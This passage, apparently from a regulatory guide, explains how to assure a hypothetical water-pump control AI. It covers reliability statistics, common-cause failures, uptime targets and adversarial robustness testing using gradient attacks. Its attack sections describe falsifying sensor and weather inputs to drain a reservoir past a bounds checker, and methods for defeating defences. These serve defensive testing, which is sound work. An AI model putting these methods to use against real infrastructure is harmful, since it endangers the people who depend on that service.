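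In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that this problem has no statistical solution. They found that classical methods of estimating reliability require an impractical amount of testing. They also found that reliability growth models, which project the future failure rate from how failures become rarer as developers fix bugs, do not remove the need for so much testing.

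Another possible solution is to have several teams write the same program separately and compare the outputs. If each of two versions failed once in 10,000 hours and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low rates. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption at higher failure rates by running 27 separately written versions of one program through a million tests. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Two pump models trained on the same plant's records would probably also fail in the same situations.

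Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian statistics, in which the assessor starts with a degree of belief and updates it with evidence. If the assessor initially gives every failure rate equal weight, then after t years without failure the probability of another s years without one is

t ÷ (t + s).

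After three clean years, the pump AI would have an even chance of three more clean years and a 0.3% chance of 1,000 more. A clean record therefore supports predictions only about as far ahead as the record is long. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

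One unsafe command a year is modest in this sense, and so are the failure rates of the switch and the checker. The plant reaches one loss in 1,000 years only when these three rates are multiplied. An operator can test each rate, but nobody can wait long enough to observe whether all three fail together as rarely as calculated. For that, the operator must rely on an engineering argument for why the failures are unrelated.

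### What prior knowledge can add

Assessors usually start with evidence from design reviews, earlier tests and experience with similar systems, and a Bayesian calculation can include it. But an assessor can make almost any system look safe by starting with a favourable belief. Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues (2011) proposed a safeguard in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can support, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic assumption compatible with them.

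Suppose reviews of the pump AI leave the assessors 90% sure that it issues at most one unsafe command in ten years. For the remaining 10%, they assume a rate just above the limit of one a year, since that kind of bad system is the hardest to expose. After T clean years, the odds that the AI breaks the limit are at most

(0.1 × e^(−T)) ÷ (0.9 × e^(−0.1T)).

The corresponding probability falls to 5% after about ten months, compared with three years under the zero-failure rule. But most of that reduction comes from the assessors' initial 90% confidence. Assessors who were only 50% sure would need 3.3 years, slightly longer than with no prior belief. A regulator that accepts the shorter test should therefore examine the grounds for that confidence as carefully as the test results.

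Prior belief also helps little when the required rate is very low. If the AI had no safeguards and was allowed at most one unsafe command in 1,000 years, the same reasoning would require 830 years without one. After three such years, the assessors' doubt would still be almost exactly the 10% they started with.

For less extreme rates, the case for measuring is stronger. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), written at a British defence laboratory, shows that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ashmore expects standards to leave out quantification for that reason, so a developer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. A national regulator can avoid this by requiring developers to measure the error rate where the limit can be tested, as it can for the pump AI, and to provide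 better safeguards where it cannot.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang, Bharti and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to use the model itself as evidence. The method divides the possible inputs into small cells. For each cell, it multiplies an estimate of how often inputs fall there in real operation by an estimate of how much of the cell the model gets wrong, then adds up the results for all cells. This suits a model with few inputs. If the pump AI used five measurements, each divided into 20 steps, there would be 3.2 million cells, which a computer can search. A model that takes images has far too many possible inputs for this. The sum also depends on accurate estimates of how often each cell occurs, and records are thinnest for the rare conditions that matter most.

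Rare-event simulation steers sampling towards inputs close to failure and corrects the resulting probability for the steering, so it takes far fewer runs to find a rare failure. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft international standard, includes such methods. Under the draft, a network passes if its estimated probability of violating a robustness property is below a critical value. That value must be set beforehand to suit the use, and the draft does not supply one. According to the draft, statistical methods of this kind give no guarantee, but they can find counterexamples that developers can then fix.

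### What the calculation assumes

The three-year figure depends on conditions that an operator can easily break without noticing. The IEC 61508 annex lists several of them as prerequisites, including that the tester detects every failure. Detecting an unsafe pump command requires a separate calculation of the future water level. If that calculation catches only half of the unsafe commands, three years with none detected support a limit of two a year, and the operator needs six such years to show a limit of one a year.

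**Independent safeguards.** The risk budget multiplies the failure rates of the checker and the switch, which is valid only if nothing causes both to fail along with the AI. A severe freeze that comes once in 20 years could do so. Ice distorts the level reading, so the AI chooses too low a speed, and the checker accepts it because it would be normal on a winter night. The same ice jams the switch. The town then loses its water once in 20 years, 50 times as often as the regulator accepts, although the AI's one mistake in 20 years is well within its limit. Separate sensors and software do not prevent such a common-cause failure. The operator has to look for shared causes, such as ice, silt, a common power supply or a technician who sets both devices wrongly on the same visit.

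The share of unsafe commands that the checker stops depends on which mistakes the AI makes. Suppose an update removes all the crude errors that the checker used to catch but leaves the subtle ones. The AI now issues one unsafe command in ten years, a tenfold improvement, but the checker stops none of them. The switch has to act as often as before, and the town is no safer. The operator should therefore measure the checker's success rate again after every update. Otherwise the regulator may credit the removal of the same errors twice, once to the AI and once to the checker.

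Tightening the checker also has a drawback. TR 5469 warns that simple limits on an AI's output can restrict it so much that it behaves like the limiter, and the operator loses the benefit of having an AI.

**Independent test cases.** Twelve decisions in the same hour rely on almost the same readings, so a condition that causes one error will probably cause several. If an AI averages one unsafe command a year but issues them in hour-long bursts of 12, it has one burst every 12 years on average. Its chance of going three years without an unsafe command is then 78%, compared with 5% if the errors were independent. The regulator can avoid this problem by counting all unsafe commands from one cause as a single episode and setting the limit at one episode a year.

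A simulator then has to supply separate situations. If decisions within an hour share their causes, each hour counts as one situation, and three years contain about 26,000 of them. Replaying the same few weeks until the simulator reaches 315,000 decisions does not supply that many. An example in the IEC 61508 annex makes a similar correction by counting only one in 100 of a program's 7.5 million runs as independent and basing the calculation on 75,000.

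**Realistic inputs.** Test conditions must occur with the same frequencies as in operation. Three actual years meet this requirement for ordinary days but may include no drought, burst main or hard freeze. The chance that they miss the once-in-20-years freeze is 86%. A tester can simulate the freeze many times and then weight the results by its true frequency. But the simulator will not include the jammed switch if the engineers who built it never thought of that failure. TR 5469 recommends validating the simulator against physical tests, partly because these can reveal hazards nobody anticipated.

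Operators with the same AI could also pool their experience, so 36 plants would collect three plant-years of operation in a month. The IEC 61508 annex permits this if the sites run the identical software version, have similar inputs and report failures effectively. Pump models trained separately for each town would not qualify, and a month of data would cover only one season.

**An unchanged model.** Evidence from one version does not automatically apply to the next. An operator who retrains the AI every three months will never collect three years of experience with any version, so most of the evidence will have to come from simulation. The problem is worse if the AI keeps learning during operation, because the model in use is no longer the one that passed the test. TR 5469's example scheme allows such learning only at usage level D, where the AI cannot affect the safety function. The pump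 AI is at level C, so it would have to finish learning before use.

The town can also change while the model stays the same. A new housing estate may push morning demand beyond anything in the test, and the old evidence then no longer applies to the town as it is. ISO/IEC's draft would have operators regularly collect data from actual use and check the network against its original thresholds, more often where the risk is higher.

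### Why an attacker breaks the argument

A trained pump model is usually deterministic, so the same readings always produce the same command. It can still have an error rate because the readings depend on weather, demand and equipment, which vary in ways that testers can treat as random. The figure of 9.5 in a million is therefore how often the plant's normal conditions produce an input that the AI handles badly.

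If such an input exists, an attacker who can falsify readings may find one whose unsafe command also passes the bounds checker, and supply it every day. This would place one demand on the switch each day. At one failure per 100 demands, the reservoir would run dry after about 100 days on average, even though the AI had passed its three-year test and the attacker had never tampered with the switch.

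More random testing would help little against an attacker. Even 315 million decisions without an error would show only that inputs that cause errors are very rare in normal operation, and an attacker needs to find only one. The regulator therefore needs a separate limit for deliberate manipulation, and a test that searches for the worst input an attacker could supply.

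## Setting uptime targets

An AI that never runs issues no unsafe commands, so it would meet any error-rate limit. A regulator therefore also needs to limit how long the AI's function may be unavailable. The usual measure is uptime, also called availability.

| Uptime | Downtime allowed in a year | In a 30-day month | Pump decisions missed in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.65 days | 7.2 hours | 1,051 |
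| 99.9% | 8.76 hours | 43 minutes | 105 |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 11 |
| 99.999% | 5.3 minutes | 26 seconds | 1 |
| 99.9999% | 32 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 1 in ten years |

### From failures and repairs to a percentage

Uptime follows from the average time between failures and the average time to repair:

uptime = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + time to repair).

If the pump AI fails once every 1,000 hours (about six weeks) and an engineer restores it in one hour, its uptime is 1,000 ÷ 1,001, or 99.9%. An AI that failed every ten hours and recovered in 36 seconds would have the same uptime, but its operators would have to deal with 100 times as many failures.

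The result also depends on what the operator counts as repair time. The US Federal Aviation Administration's reliability handbook (FAA, 2008) defines mean time to repair as the average time a trained technician needs once at the machine with the right tools and spare parts. "Mean down time" adds travel, administrative delays, waiting for parts and preventive maintenance. If the pump plant's technician needs three hours to get there, each outage lasts four hours and uptime drops to 99.6%, or 35 hours of downtime a year.

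The handbook distinguishes three kinds of availability. Inherent availability counts only hardware failures, not software or power failures, so almost any AI would score well on it. Equipment and service availability counts every unplanned outage, and operational availability counts planned outages too. Suppose the operator installs a retrained pump model every three months and each installation takes two hours. The resulting eight hours of downtime a year would use nearly all that a 99.9% target allows, but would lower only operational availability. A regulator should ask for the operational figure for control of the pumps as a whole, because the town also needs water during planned maintenance.

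### When an AI counts as "up"

On 14 August 2003, a blackout left 50 million people in North America without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. It happened partly because a program in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had stopped working while the computers around it seemed to be working normally. The official account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*.

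Grid operators depend on alarms because nobody can watch every reading at once. FirstEnergy's last valid alarm came in at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled on a single event, and new data piled up until its buffers overflowed. The rest of the system went on collecting correct readings, but nothing warned the operators that the alarms had failed, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. When a neighbouring utility phoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly tripped, the operator dismissed the report.

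The server running the alarm program failed at 14:41. A standby server automatically took over its programs, including the stalled alarm program, and failed 13 minutes later. IT staff restarted the first server at 15:08, and the startup diagnostics listed every expected process as running, but the alarms were still frozen. The IT staff did not check with the control room and first heard of the alarm problem when an operator told them at 15:42. By then three high-voltage lines had failed after touching overgrown trees.

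The alarms had been out for almost an hour and a half, but both servers had been down together for only 14 minutes of that time. An uptime figure based on the servers would have missed most of the outage. NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, noted in a separate investigation that FirstEnergy had no periodic check on the alarm program itself. According to *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the support staff would have been unaware of the failure for at least 40 minutes even if they had done everything else right.

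The operator of the pump AI could run such a check every hour by giving a copy of the model stored readings with a known correct answer. This would reveal a stalled program but not a frozen sensor. Frozen data is easy to overlook. FirstEnergy's paper charts kept scrolling while the pens drew a flat line at the last valid value, and there is no sign that any operator noticed.

A regulator could therefore count the pump AI as up only when it is running, responding on time, receiving valid inputs and operating within the conditions in which engineers tested it. The table uses invented figures to divide its 8.76 hours of yearly downtime among these four requirements.

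| Condition | Example of a failure | Hours lost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Running | The server crashes | 0.9 |
| On time | A congested network delays the command past its deadline | 0.9 |
| Valid inputs | The level sensor freezes at its last reading | 2.6 |
| Tested conditions | A heatwave pushes demand beyond anything in the tests | 4.4 |

An operator would report 99.99% uptime if it counted only crashes, but 99.9% if it counted all four conditions. The last condition is the most debatable, because a model may cope with a heatwave it has never seen. But nobody has evidence that it will, and the operator can count those hours as uptime once it has tested the model on hotter weather. CISA also treats availability as more than whether the computer is running, and lists reduced availability among the effects of poor data and model drift.

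Valid inputs may be the hardest condition to meet. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, uses a state estimator, a conventional program that calculates the condition of the whole grid from measurements and a network model. The *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* by Texas RE, the regional body that oversees grid reliability, reports that over 99.98% of the estimator's runs reached a solution, against a goal of 97%. Availability was only about 96% for the measurements overall and 92.4% for those most critical to the estimator. The estimator can tolerate gaps because it combines many overlapping measurements. A pump AI with a single level sensor has no such overlap, so 92.4% availability would leave it without valid inputs for about four weeks a year.

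The definition of "down" matters just as much when operators have to report outages. In April 2019 a revised NERC standard clarified that US control centres had to report only a complete loss of monitoring or control lasting at least 30 minutes. According to NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021), reported events fell from 88 in 2018 to 58 in 2020. Most of the fall was in partial failures, such as the loss of a state estimator, which NERC thinks companies no longer saw a need to report. Losses of the basic SCADA system rose from 24 in 2019 to 30 in 2020, while the total kept falling.

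### Targets and records in existing services

The FAA's *National Airspace System Requirements Document* (2014) requires at least 99.999% availability for safety-critical air traffic services, 99.9% for essential ones and 99% for routine ones. A single outage of five and a half minutes in a safety-critical service would exceed a year's allowance. Scott McCartney, an aviation consultant, describes telecommunications failures at some of the busiest US airports in 2025 that sometimes left controllers unable to talk to pilots for minutes. He cites an FAA figure that equipment problems caused about 300% more minutes of flight delay that year than the average for 2010 to 2024. Delay also depends on how many aircraft are waiting, so this figure can't be converted into uptime, but it doesn't suggest that the equipment is improving.

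Grid control rooms use energy management systems to monitor and control the network. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) puts the systems' measured availability at 99.992% for 2020 to 2024, or about 42 minutes of downtime a year. The average outage lasted 77 minutes. Actual availability was probably lower, because the 99.992% figure counts only reportable events, which lasted more than 30 minutes.

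The industry had 42 such events in 2024, up from 33 the year before, and in 27 of them a control room completely lost the ability to monitor or control its grid. No customer lost power in any of the 42, because a grid can usually run for an hour without its control room. But in 2003 the outage coincided with failing lines, and the operators did not know they had lost their alarms.

The traditional goal for telephone exchanges is "five nines", or 99.999% uptime. The International Telecommunication Union's recommendation on AI in telecom networks sets no binding target for the AI. According to CADE, operators following it would track the AI's inputs, accuracy, drift and use of computing power. These measurements would show an operator much of the downtime that a server log does not record.

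An AI that runs in a cloud provider's data centre also depends on the connection to the plant. If the provider and the connection each reach 99.9% uptime and fail independently, the pump AI can be up at most 99.8% of the time. That means at least 17.5 hours of downtime a year, twice what a 99.9% target allows, even without sensor faults. In some of the 2024 grid outages, companies ran their main systems at one control centre and operated them from another. Operators lost monitoring and control when the encrypted link between the two collapsed or its software licence expired, though the systems themselves may have been running perfectly. A provider's own uptime figure is therefore weak evidence of the uptime a plant will get, especially if the figure counts late answers as uptime.

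### The uptime of the AI and the uptime of the service

The public has little interest in whether an AI or a simpler program is running the pumps. When the AI fails, the fallback controller takes over, so the service, here meaning automatic control of the pumps, is down only if both are down at once. Suppose each is up 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, the share of time in which both are down is

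0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001.

Two controllers with nearly nine hours of downtime a year each would then give a service with 32 seconds, or 99.9999% uptime.

This result depends almost entirely on independence. If common-cause failures, which disable both controllers at once, account for 10% of each controller's downtime, the service is down for

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

of the time. Its uptime is now about 99.99%, with 53 minutes of downtime a year, which is 100 times as much as before. Nearly all of it comes from the shared faults. If the operator removed every fault that affects the AI alone, the service would gain about 26 seconds a year. Halving the shared faults would gain 26 minutes.

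A better AI is therefore a poor way to improve the service, and the operator should first look at what the two controllers share. Both may read the same level sensor, send commands through the same network and draw power from the same supply. FirstEnergy's servers were separate machines but shared the stalled program. NERC describes a company that lost all monitoring and control after it replaced a failed GPS clock and set up the new time source incorrectly.

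The FAA deals with this by pairing services that have separate components and data paths, with both active at all times so that a controller can choose either one. The two may share a power source only if engineers have designed it to minimise failures that would cut off both. For power and cooling systems, the handbook recommends standard configurations instead of a share of an overall availability target, because these systems typically violate the independence on which the calculation depends. A water regulator could similarly require separate level sensors and power supplies for the AI and the fallback. An inspector can check this in an afternoon, whereas measuring the 10% would take years, since a plant like this might have one shared outage a year.

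The calculation also assumes that the fallback always takes over when the AI fails. In its handbook, the FAA gives the example of a pair of servers that each fail once in 30,000 hours and take half an hour to repair. If automatic recovery always works, the pair fails once in a billion hours. If it works 99% of the time, the pair fails once in 1.5 million hours, and at 95%, once in 300,000 hours. The FAA concludes that reliability predictions for such systems have little credibility, because nobody can estimate accurately enough how often recovery will succeed.

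Suppose one handover in 100 at the pump plant fails, leaving the pumps without control until someone repairs the AI. This adds 1% of the AI's yearly downtime, or just over five minutes, to the time the pumps spend without control. That is ten times the 32 seconds calculated for independent controllers, but it matters much less once shared faults are included.

### When caution counts as downtime

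An uptime target for the AI can give the operator a reason to weaken a safeguard such as the bounds checker. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects one in 1,000 safe commands, and the plant runs on the fallback for 30 minutes after each rejection. With 105,120 decisions a year, the plant would have about 105 needless handovers and spend almost 53 hours on the fallback. AI uptime would fall to 99.4%, even if the AI itself never failed.

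Those 53 hours hardly affect the service. They slightly raise the electricity bill and, because the fallback is down 0.1% of the time, add about three minutes of lost control a year. But they put an operator with a 99.9% target for the AI at six times its allowed downtime, and the easiest remedy is to loosen the checker.

If wider limits reduce the wrong rejections to one in 6,000, the time on the fallback drops to 8.76 hours a year, and the AI's uptime by this count returns to exactly 99.9%. But the checker also misses two in ten unsafe commands instead of one. At one unsafe command a year, the risk of the town losing its water doubles, from once in 1,000 years to once in 500. The regulator would see the uptime figure improve but might never learn that wider limits caused it.

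Operators may also come to see the checker as a nuisance. At the permitted rate, the AI issues one unsafe command a year, so over 99% of the rejections are false alarms. CISA advises operators to understand how an AI system's false positives compare with its true ones, and warns that alarm errors can cause unnecessary downtime. The same comparison is useful for a checker that guards an AI. But a high proportion of false alarms does not prove that a checker is too strict. If a missed command can cut off a town's water, spending 105 half-hours on a slightly more expensive controller may be worthwhile.

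### Writing the target

The simplest way to resolve the conflict is to set the binding target for the service and leave the AI's uptime to the operator, who already wants the AI running because it saves electricity. This works if the fallback can do the job for as long as necessary. It works less well where the fallback is a few people doing the AI's work by hand. Swissgrid's staff hardly had time for that analysis even before the AI took it over, so a regulator there might reasonably want a minimum uptime for the AI as well.

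If the AI does need its own target, the regulator can count safe handovers separately from downtime. The FAA similarly excludes an automatic recovery from downtime if it succeeds within the prescribed time, but limits how often such recoveries may happen. For the pump AI, half-hours on the fallback after a rejection would be counted separately, and more than, say, 150 handovers in a year would lead to an investigation of the AI and the checker. A fine at that point would restore the incentive to loosen the checker. Counting safe handovers separately also gives the operator a reason to record a crashed server as one, so the classification should be based on an automatic record of what triggered each handover.

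A cap on the longest outage is also useful because a percentage limits only total downtime. At 99.9%, a service may be down each year for 105 five-minute periods or for 8.76 hours at once. The short outages would barely change the water level, but if the long one stopped the pumps of a reservoir holding six hours' water, the town would depend on the low-level switch. The cap should be based on how long the plant can manage without control, so two hours might suit this reservoir and a much longer limit might suit one that holds three days' water.

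An uptime target is stricter when it is measured over a shorter period. A single two-hour outage leaves uptime for the year at 99.98%, which meets a 99.9% target, but lowers uptime for the month to 99.7%, which misses it. Calendar months can still miss a long outage that falls across two of them. If an 80-minute outage starts 40 minutes before the end of June, each month has only 40 minutes of downtime and both meet the target. A rolling 30-day window counts all 80 minutes together, which is enough to miss the target.

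Meeting an uptime target depends more on luck when the measurement period is short. An AI that fails every 1,000 hours on average and takes one hour to repair has an average uptime of 99.9%. It would still miss a monthly 99.9% target about half the time, because a single failure exceeds the 43 minutes of downtime allowed. It would also miss a yearly target about half the time, because its average uptime is equal to the target. An AI that fails half as often would miss the yearly target in only about one year in 29. An operator who has to meet 99.9% every year therefore needs a system that averages about 99.95%.

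Even a year is too short to measure uptime when shared faults are rare. If the pump plant's common-cause downtime came in a single 4.4-hour outage every five years, the service would look almost perfect for four years and then drop to 99.95% in the fifth. A regulator could assess the 99.99% target over five years but apply the two-hour cap from the first day, so it could act on a dangerous outage without waiting for the five-year average.

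## Testing robustness with gradient attacks

An error-rate limit and an uptime target describe how the pump AI performs in ordinary conditions. To test how it handles falsified inputs, a laboratory has to search for the most harmful ones, because random trials seldom find them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion trials.

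A gradient attack speeds up the search by using the model's derivatives, which measure how strongly the output reacts to a slight change in each input. Before running one, the tester has to decide what the attacker may change and what counts as damage.

### The attack budget

The attack budget defines which inputs a test attacker may change and how much it may change each one. A test without a budget is meaningless, because any controller fails if an attacker can change every input without limit. The table gives an invented budget for the pump AI.

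| Input | How an attacker could reach it | Largest change | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water level | Sensor or plant network | 10 cm | A larger error would contradict the flow meters |
| Flow to the town | Meter or plant network | 10 m³ an hour | A larger error would contradict the pressure readings |
| Forecast temperature | Outside weather service | 5 °C | The plant compares two forecasts |
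| Forecast rainfall | Outside weather service | 4 mm | The plant compares two forecasts |
| Electricity tariff | None | 0 | The plant stores the contract prices itself |

Sensor accuracy is only a starting point for choosing the size of the simulated attack. If the level sensor is normally accurate to 2 centimetres, the AI has to cope with errors of that size anyway. An attacker can falsify readings by more than that, until some other check raises an alarm. The operator should find that point by feeding false readings of increasing size to the plant's own checks. Otherwise the operator could make the test easier just by claiming that its checks are strict.

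Physical limits can narrow the budget. The water level cannot rise faster than the pumps can fill the reservoir at full speed, so the tester can leave out false readings that show a faster rise, provided the plant has a check that would reject them. The budget also needs a duration, because a false reading that lasts five minutes barely changes the water level, but six hours of false readings affect 72 decisions.

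The budget should allow for an attacker who knows the AI well. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker has complete knowledge of the model and its defences, apart from small secrets that the defender can easily replace, such as encryption keys. The tester therefore needs the model itself, though an operator worried about trade secrets could insist on testing at its premises. Corrupting the training data is a different kind of attack and needs its own controls.

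### What the attack should maximise

If the AI's demand forecast is too low, the reservoir can drain, while a forecast that is too high by the same amount only wastes electricity. A tester who searches for the input that causes the largest forecast error may therefore miss the most harmful one.

Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, simulated the effects of feeding false weather data into forecasts of Swiss electricity demand. When the false data pushed the forecast up, the simulated operator started more generators than it needed. On some days this added four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000. When the data pushed the forecast down, the operator started too few generators and had to cut off some customers.

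For the pump plant, the tester can connect the AI to a simple simulation of the reservoir and search for the false readings that make the water level fall furthest over the next six hours. The simulation has to include the bounds checker, because a command that the checker rejects cannot drain the reservoir. If the tester instead searched for the false readings that produce the lowest pump speed, the search would find a speed near zero, the checker would reject it, and the AI would seem safe. The search would miss a moderately low speed at 7 a.m. that might pass the checker and drain the reservoir. Even a perfect search can miss a successful attack if it maximises a poor measure of success. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found this kind of mistake in several published tests in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

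### Projected gradient descent

The usual search method is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) promoted as a general test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls it arguably the most widely used attack of its type. The tester starts from a real set of inputs and repeats one small change many times:

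xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ)) ).

- xₖ is the set of altered inputs after k steps.
- L is the damage that the tester wants to maximise, here the fall in the water level.
- ∇L is the gradient, a list of slopes with one for each input. A slope of 2 means that raising that input slightly increases the damage by twice as much.
- "sign" keeps only the direction of each slope, so every input moves by a full step up or down however steep its slope is.
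- α is the step size. It is convenient to set it as a fraction of each input's permitted change, because the inputs have different units.
- Π is the projection. If a step takes an input outside the attack budget, the projection puts it back at the nearest permitted value.

In an invented example, the AI predicts the town's demand in cubic metres an hour. Each extra degree of forecast temperature raises the prediction by 2, each extra millimetre of rain lowers it by 1, and each extra cubic metre an hour of measured flow raises it by 0.5. The sensitivities are therefore 2, −1 and 0.5. The budget allows changes of up to 5 degrees, 4 millimetres and 10 cubic metres an hour.

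To make the forecast too low, the attack lowers the temperature, raises the rainfall and lowers the flow. With a step size of a quarter of each permitted change, every step lowers the forecast by 4.75. After four steps all three inputs are at their limits, and the projection stops them from going further. The forecast is now too low by

2 × 5 + 1 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 19 cubic metres an hour.

If the three errors were independent and random, with every value inside the budget equally likely, they would partly cancel out. The typical error (the standard deviation) would be

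√((10² + 4² + 5²) ÷ 3) ≈ 7.

Only about one random trial in 9,600 would come within one unit of the worst case. The gap between the typical random error and the worst case widens with more inputs. With 100 equally influential inputs, the worst case is about 17 times the typical random error.

This forecast is linear, so its slopes are the same everywhere and a single large step would have been enough. In a neural network the slopes change from point to point, so the attack recalculates them at every step. The attack can also stop at a minor peak and miss a higher one. Testers therefore restart it from several random points inside the budget and keep the worst result. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 starts on each of several images and found that all the attacks did similar amounts of damage. They took this as evidence that more damaging attacks would be hard to find with gradients. A pump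 model may behave differently, and Carlini and colleagues advise using at least ten starts.

### What to report

A laboratory should report three figures. The worst-case deviation is the greatest damage found within the budget. The attack success rate is the share of starting situations from which the attack causes unacceptable harm. The smallest damaging change is the smallest alteration that causes unacceptable harm. The tester can find it by repeating the attack with smaller and larger budgets.

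Suppose the reservoir would run short if the small forecast were too low by 12 or more. The forecast's worst-case deviation is 19, so the attack succeeds. The smallest change that would cause a shortage is 12 ÷ 19, or 63% of the budget, which means errors of 3.2 °C, 2.5 mm and 6.3 m³ an hour. Random errors within the full budget would cause a shortage less than 4% of the time.

*Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbation that Renders DC-OPF Infeasible* (2025) studies the smallest change in electricity demand that would leave a power grid's DC-OPF without a solution. DC-OPF is a simplified calculation of how much each power station should generate.

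A low attack success rate can be falsely reassuring. If an attack works in only 1% of situations, about three of the pump AI's 288 daily decisions are still vulnerable, and an attacker can wait for one. Carlini and colleagues suggest reporting the mean or median of the smallest damaging change, which is reasonable for comparing two models. But a regulator should ask for the lowest value found in any situation, because a patient attacker would wait for that situation.

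The success rate should also combine all the attacks that the laboratory tried. If one attack succeeds in 3% of situations and another succeeds in a different 3%, the AI is vulnerable in 6% of situations.

A curve of attack success rate against budget also shows how much margin the AI has. If no attack succeeds when the level reading can be wrong by 10 centimetres, but half succeed at 11, the AI has passed with almost no margin.

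### How a robustness test can mislead

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists. A failed attack may only mean that the tester searched badly.

One cause is a model that is easy to fool but has no useful gradient. Suppose the pump AI rounds the level reading to the nearest 10 centimetres. Readings of 2.06 and 2.14 metres both become 2.1. A slight change usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack leaves the reading unchanged. But lowering the reading from 2.06 to 2.04 metres changes the rounded value by 10 centimetres. Random forests, which K-water uses at its Hwaseong plant, are similar because their output changes only in jumps. A laboratory that ran an ordinary gradient attack on one would find no way to fool it and might declare it perfectly robust.

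*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Seven depended on hidden gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. Where a defence contained a step such as rounding, they kept it when calculating the model's output but replaced it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Where a defence added random noise, they averaged the gradient over many runs. They also listed five signs that a defence hides its gradients.

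| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One large step does more damage than many small ones | The longer search has probably got stuck |
| An attack that ignores the gradient does better than one that uses it | The gradient is pointing the wrong way |
| An attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails | Unlimited changes should defeat any model |
| Random trials find a harmful input that the gradient attack missed | A working search would have found it |
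| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | The larger budget allows more harmful inputs |

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue against treating the absence of these signs as proof that a defence is sound, as other researchers had begun to do, because the five signs do not cover every case. A laboratory should therefore investigate when it sees one of them, but should not pass an AI just because it sees none.

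Weak attack settings can also give false reassurance. If the tester of the small forecast took four steps, each only 1% of the budget, the attack would find a deviation of 0.76 and miss the other 18. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to check whether the attack improves. Between 100 and 1,000 steps are usually enough for common image models, but they mention a case that needed a million.

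*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks designed so that the tester does not have to make these choices. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that halve the step size when progress stalls, one searches for the smallest change to the input that causes an error, and one does not use gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. All but two were less robust than their developers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10%.

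Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. A laboratory would have to adapt it for the pump AI, because AutoAttack is designed for classifiers, which choose among categories, while the pump AI outputs a speed. For small networks built from straight-line pieces, a laboratory can also compare the attack found by gradient search with the strongest possible one. *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) uses exact optimisation to find the strongest attack on a load forecaster of this kind within a given budget.

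Developers can also tune a defence to one attack. Tamponi and colleagues note that low-quality training data makes this worse, because a model trained to resist attacks may then look robust only against weaker ones. Tramèr and colleagues used known tools to break all 13 published defences they re-examined, even though the developers of almost all of them had already tried attacks designed for their own defence. They conclude that attacks designed for a specific defence cannot be automated, because someone has to study each defence and decide which part to target. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the cycle of new defences and successful attacks as ongoing. A regulator therefore cannot rely only on a list of approved attack software and has to pay for expert time as well.

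*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of more than 120 image classifiers, runs AutoAttack on every model and invites outside researchers to submit attacks designed for particular ones. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces its table from about 2024. The leading model classified 93.27% of ordinary images correctly, but only 71.07% under attack. Newer models may have scored higher. Defences have improved since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues reached 46% under attack on the same collection of small images. These scores cannot serve as a pass mark for a pump AI, because its inputs and the harm it can do are different.

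### Experiments on power-grid models

The Swiss study shows how much small input changes can affect the physical system. In it, Chen and colleagues trained three neural networks to forecast national demand from past demand, weather forecasts and the calendar. The average error was between 1.5% and 1.7% on genuine data, but rose to between 9% and 13% when an attacker was allowed to alter the temperature forecasts by up to 4 °F (2.2 °C).

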